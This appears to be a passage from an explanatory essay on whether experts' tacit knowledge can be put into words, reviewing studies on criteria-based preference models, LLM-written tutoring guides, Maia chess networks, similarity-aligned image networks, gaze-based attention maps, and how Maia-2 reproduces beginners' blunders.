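- The program model uses only checks that a computer can run. For a proposed change to a piece of software, one check counts the tests that used to fail and now pass.
- The criteria model adds criteria in words, and a language model scores every text on each of them. One criterion for short stories was "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
- The full model is a language model trained on the texts and the judgments themselves, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has described. The researchers trained it with and without the criteria scores and reported the better result.

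A model's score is the chance that it ranks a text people favoured above one they didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. At predicting upvotes for stories on Reddit, the criteria model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the articulability gap was 0.127. To express this as a share, the researchers subtracted the 0.5 that guessing would earn from both scores and divided:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57 percent

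The criteria therefore captured 57 percent of what the full model could predict. Readers' votes also vary in ways that neither model could predict, and a better full model would lower this percentage.

| What the models predicted | Share that the criteria captured |
|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 58% |
| Acceptance of research papers | 61% |
| Prizes for research papers | 64% |
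| Upvotes for jokes | about 85% |
| Stories on best-of lists | all of it |

Across each whole field, the criteria captured at least 85 percent in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and academic research. They could capture less on individual tasks, missing up to 28 percent in coding and 26 percent in mathematics. On a mathematics forum, programs that checked for correctness scored at most 0.55 at predicting which answer the asker would accept, while criteria such as "airtight steps, no hidden assumptions" scored 0.65 to 0.66.

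### Missing criteria and misleading cues

A gap could appear simply because the list of criteria is too short. On story upvotes, the criteria model's score rose from 0.607 with eight criteria to 0.665 with 144, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that it would level off at 0.668. They based such estimates on a method that ecologists use to work out how many species they haven't caught yet. Suppose the last round of searching raised the score by G, and a fraction μ of the criteria it proposed were new. The criteria still missing should then add at most about

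Gμ + Gμ² + Gμ³ + … = G × μ/(1 − μ),

as if each further round added a fraction μ of what the round before it had added. If the last round added 0.004 and 40 percent of its proposals were new, the rest would be worth no more than about 0.003.

This assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested this by cutting their searches short at 30 points and checking how much the remaining rounds had added. The amount stayed within the estimate every time. But the check covers only criteria that these methods eventually find, so it provides little evidence about any that an experienced editor would name but a language model would never propose.

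They also improved the wording of the criteria, which added at most 0.05 to the score, and estimated that an ideal judge would change the score by at most 0.031. Other ways of combining the criteria made no difference.

The full model could also be relying on cues that go along with popularity but have nothing to do with the writing. For example, horror prompts might attract both first-person stories and more votes. The researchers tested whether the full model could still predict the votes from scrambled text, whether a cue still mattered among similar texts, and whether a language model rated the cue as irrelevant to quality. These tests caught cues that the researchers had planted, such as a footnote mark on 55 percent of popular jokes and 15 percent of unpopular ones. On story upvotes, correcting for 70 misleading cues lowered the full model's score by about 0.05. The 57 percent figure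 is based on the uncorrected score and is the low end of the researchers' range, which runs to about 66 percent.

Two annotators then looked at texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria model didn't, and described what they had in common. They mentioned clear writing, a twist and novelty, so the gap is not always due to a missing word. Judging whether a text is novel also requires knowing what others have already written. The full model had been trained on thousands of texts from the same source, while the language model that scored the criteria had not. An editor who knows the field might apply the word "novel" much better. Spangher and colleagues count this background as part of what a community teaches its members, and they avoid claiming that the gap is tacit knowledge.

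### Automated criteria and experts' choices

No expert wrote criteria for this study. Language models proposed some, and others came from a collection of 53,413 that people had written for sources such as online rubrics and professional guides. A language model did all the scoring. The gap therefore reflects what automated articulation leaves out, and experts' own words might leave out less or more. An experienced editor might know a criterion that the search missed. But the search could use data on which texts had won, and it found criteria that few people would give as their reason for liking something, such as how likely a joke was to spread, which was one of the strongest criteria for jokes.

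The criteria also captured more of the preference when editors or juries had picked a few texts from a large pool than when a crowd had voted. Across 28 tasks, the criteria tended to miss more when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a community. A simpler possibility is that people in a crowd vote for many different reasons, which no short list can cover. Either way, the 57 percent for story upvotes is a poor guide to how much a chess master or a surgeon could say. But even for research prizes, which experts award, the criteria missed about a third of what the full model could predict.

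Even a share of 100 percent wouldn't show that experts use the criteria. Similarly, the formula that predicted radiologists' diagnoses didn't show which signs they looked for.

### What selecting by criteria loses

The gap matters when a model has to choose among texts. Spangher and colleagues had both models pick one item from each group, where people had already made a choice. The full model's picks matched people's choices more often in 13 of 16 tasks. Its advantage was 17 percentage points for citations and 6 for story upvotes.

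Developers now improve AI models mainly with written principles, scoring criteria and automatic checks. To see what such training might lose, the researchers had both models rank a pool of mostly machine-written stories for each writing prompt, then checked where each model's top-ranked story fell in the other's ranking. On average, the full model's top story fell at the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top story fell at only the 60th percentile of the full model's.

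Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For example, of 22 stories for a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked highest a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. The full model ranked highest a first-person story with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top story about tenth.

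Choosing stories by the stated criteria lost more of the full model's score than choosing by the full model lost of the criteria model's score. Part of this gap is built into the comparison, because the full model can learn the criteria from the texts, while the criteria model has access only to the criteria. No people judged the generated stories, so we know only that the full model scored others higher. The researchers also picked stories from a pool instead of training a language model to satisfy the criteria. Training could make the loss larger or smaller.

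### Guidance drawn from tutors' replies

To compare experts' own advice with advice inferred from their behaviour, researchers need both for the same skill. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, found such a case in maths tutoring. An earlier project had collected 700 online conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. It had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned their answers into a three-step guide.

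Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process as a list of steps. It wrote one guide with no limit on the number of steps and another with exactly three. It also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations.

The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored maths. Each person received one of the guides or no guide, and replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far each group's average rating fell below that of the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

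| Guide | People | Points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Language model, no conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Language model, conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Interviews with expert tutors | 87 | 0.43 |
| Language model, conversations, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices using the unrestricted guide did about as well as the experts and scored 0.52 points higher than novices using the interview guide. The difference between the two novice groups was 0.82 points for caring and about 0.2 points for usefulness, and the usefulness difference was too small to rule out chance.

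The unrestricted guide had eight steps, two of which were to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. About 60 percent of the replies opened with a phrase such as "Good try". In the interview guide, encouraging the pupil was one of many strategies listed.

The language model's guide had eight steps and the interview guide had three, which may partly explain why the language model's guide did better. When it was also limited to three steps, it did no better than the interview guide. But the guide written without conversations had nine steps and did no better either, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The language model's advantage seems to have depended on both the experts' replies and a guide longer than three steps. Each group saw only one version of its guide, though, so a few well-chosen phrases could account for much of the difference. The interview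 guide might have done as well if the interviewers had asked the tutors for eight plain instructions.

In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies and also rated how human they sounded. With the unrestricted guides, its replies scored 0.25 points higher than with the interview guide and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. This counts against the claim that the guides explain the experts, since replies that outscore the experts' differ from what experts do. General tutoring tips from two university websites did about as well overall, but the unrestricted guides did better on usefulness, so the conversations did contribute something specific to maths.

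GPT-4o's ratings are probably better evidence about caring than about usefulness. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of the replies, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. No pupils took part. The main results held with newer models, but with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the interview guide did better than anything the language model wrote.

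Cho and colleagues' study is evidence that a language model can write a useful lesson from experts' behaviour without asking them to explain it. They present their results as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell, but the evidence for that is weaker. The tutors may have left out praise because it seemed too obvious to mention, and the surgeons may have left out the patient's consent for the same reason.

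### Predicting players' moves

Researchers can also align a model to experts' behaviour instead of the written guide. In chess, the obvious target is the moves people play. The original Maia was a set of nine networks, each trained on games by players at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900 (*Learning to Imitate with Less*, 2025). Maia-2 covered all levels with a single network that also takes the players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the network in which Litman traced knight forks. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on imitating strong and individual players, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves.

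Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on fast games from the website Lichess and tested it on 884,049 positions from other Lichess games. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which a network can easily memorize, and moves made in serious time trouble. Maia-3 predicted the player's move 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 51.6 percent for Maia. A player has, on average, more than 30 legal moves.

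Some of the improvement came from giving the network earlier positions from the game. Maia and Maia-2 receive only the current board, while Maia-3 also receives the previous seven positions. Earlier positions rarely affect which move is best, but they help predict what people play, probably because players follow plans. Even an accurate "outpost" label on a single position can't record such a plan.

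No network could predict every move, because people with the same rating choose differently in the same position. If 60 percent of them retreat a knight and 40 percent trade it, a network that always predicts the retreat gets the best possible score but never predicts the trade. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual measure for missing this natural variability in human decisions.

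Researchers can reduce this problem by modelling one player at a time. *Matilda* reports that adjusting Maia to an individual raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that person's games, while a newer method needs only about 20. Modelling individuals also avoids treating experts as interchangeable, which would have been a mistake with Slovic's two stockbrokers.

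A network can match many human moves and still lack a human habit. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases in Maia's moves when it played in a team with the engine Leela. It found most of them, but Maia showed no stronger bias than Leela against moving pieces backwards, although people tend to prefer advancing. The missing bias could be a result of the setting, since the test games may have led to positions unlike those Maia was trained on.

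Monroe and colleagues also broke Maia-3's internal activity down into thousands of features and examined a sample. Many matched concepts that players have names for, such as forks and pins, although nobody had given the network these concepts as targets. Some features seemed meaningless until the researchers checked which squares they responded to. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and it relies on people naming a feature after looking at the positions that activate it most. Still, it suggests that stated concepts can help describe a network trained only on moves.

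### Matching judgments of similarity

Most skills don't produce millions of recorded moves, but researchers can instead ask people to compare things without giving reasons. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Someone who picks the fish from a dog, a wolf and a fish has judged the dog and the wolf to be the most similar pair.

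The researchers first adjusted an existing image network so that its representations agreed with an existing set of such choices. In the adjusted network, each picture is a list of numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the similarity of the two pictures. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the similarities of the three pairs into probabilities. For example, suppose the similarities are 2 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and fish, and 0 for wolf and fish. The probability that dog and wolf are the closest pair is

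e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 67 percent,

so the network picks the fish with 67 percent confidence. The researchers trained it to match how uncertain people were as well as which picture they chose.

The researchers used this network to label a much larger set of picture triplets, then trained other image networks to reproduce its probabilities. To test them, they collected new choices from 473 people. When the three pictures showed broadly different kinds of things, the networks had chosen the most common human answer 36 to 57 percent of the time before training, where guessing would give 33 percent. After training, they chose it 66 to 69 percent of the time, more often than a typical person, who matched the majority of the others 62 percent of the time. For finer distinctions within a category, the networks improved less and stayed below the human level of agreement.

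The training also made the networks more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons in which they had only one labelled example of each category to learn from. On photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. One network had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures. After the training, it placed them near other animals.

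The results include some evidence about the decision process. People take longer over hard choices, and the trained networks were less certain on those triplets. For triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5 after training, although the researchers didn't train the networks directly on response times.

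But one person may exclude the fish because it lives in water and another because it has no legs. Both make the same choice, so the network learns nothing about their different reasons. Similarity also depends on the purpose of the comparison, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't take such context into account. They add that a perfect match with human judgments may not be desirable, because people and cultures differ and the judgments contain mistakes.

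Researchers could give chess masters the same task by asking them to pick the odd one out of three positions. The researchers would have to tell them what the comparison is for, because two positions with the same pawn structure may call for opposite plans. A master could reasonably group those two together when thinking about structure and separate them when choosing a move.

### Matching gaze and brain activity

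Where people look can reveal a cue they don't mention. In *Cognitive Reinforcement*, Armengol-Urpi, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained people to sort images into two groups by a rule they weren't told. Each image had one shape on the left and another on the right, and only one side mattered. According to MIT's account of the study, carried by Neuroscience News as *Tacit Knowledge*, 30 volunteers each judged more than 120 images.

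The researchers tracked the volunteers' eyes and recorded their brain waves. The two shapes flickered at different rates, too fast for anyone to notice, and a volunteer's brain waves synchronized with the flicker of the shape she was paying attention to. The researchers could therefore tell which shape had her attention even when she wasn't looking at it.

As the volunteers improved, both measures shifted towards the side that mattered, but in a survey they said they had been looking at the whole image. The researchers then showed some of them maps of their own attention, and this group improved more than an equally trained group that saw no maps.

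The survey answers may be more accurate than they seem. Someone who looks at both sides, but longer at one, could truthfully say she looked at the whole image. A more specific question, of the kind Newell and Shanks's criticism calls for, might have shown that she had some idea which side was more useful.

A map shows a volunteer which half of the image to concentrate on. A sentence could have done the same, but the map was useful because the researchers could draw it without first asking her to put the cue into words. It doesn't show the rule, which combined shape, colour and pattern.

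Armengol-Urpi and colleagues suggest that machine learning systems could also learn from such data, though they didn't train one. A chess network trained to attend to the squares that masters look at might match their gaze closely and still evaluate the position differently. A master may look at a knight because it is strong or because it is in danger, and her gaze would be on the same square in both cases.

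### The same blunder from different processes

Two chess programs could imitate a player rated 1100 by leaving a rook where the opponent can take it. One program misses the threat, while the other detects it but plays the move that an 1100-rated player usually plays. Because their moves are identical, we can't tell from those moves which program works more like the player. Even a record of the player's moves in every possible position wouldn't be enough, since a program could in principle reproduce them by looking up each move in a table.

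In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two programs Maia-2 resembles. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders when told to play like a weak player and finds the best move when told to play like a stronger one. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes averaged about 96 percent accuracy at every playing level, so the network still contained information about threats when it played badly.

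Probe accuracy doesn't show that a network can use the information, so the researchers also retrained the network separately for each concept, changing only the final layer, which turns its activity into moves. At the lowest playing level, retraining raised the share of test positions in which the network found the best move from 14.4 percent to 82.8 percent.

The final layer might have learned this from examples at the low level, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a new final layer trained only on the network's activity when it was playing at its highest level. This layer still found the best move 80.0 percent of the time at the lowest level. The researchers also strengthened features linked to the relevant concept without retraining the network, which raised accuracy to 42.7 percent, while strengthening random features raised it to only 16.3 percent.

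Maia-2 therefore resembles the second program, at least for concepts that anyone can check on the current board. The researchers didn't test long-term plans or positional judgments, and they don't claim to have found the only way Maia-2 adjusts its play.

This matters when such a network is used in place of a person. For example, a teacher might test a lesson on a simulated pupil that makes the usual mistakes. If the teacher points out the threat to the rook, a network that had already represented the threat may respond differently from a pupil who hadn't seen it.

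Jiao and colleagues didn't examine any human players, so we don't know that real beginners differ from Maia-2. A beginner may also see that her rook is in danger but fail to find a good reply. In the eye-movement studies, strong players missed a mate while hardly looking at the squares involved, but beginners' blunders could have other causes.

To find out, researchers need data besides moves. They could record beginners' eye movements and response times, or use spoken reasoning to narrow down the possible explanations, as Xie and colleagues did for choices between gambles. They could also ask a beginner, right after her move, whether any of her pieces is under attack. She can answer without knowing why she chose the move, and the researchers can check her answer against the board. If beginners usually miss the attack in positions where it is easy to read from Maia-2's activity, the network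 reproduces their mistakes through a different process.
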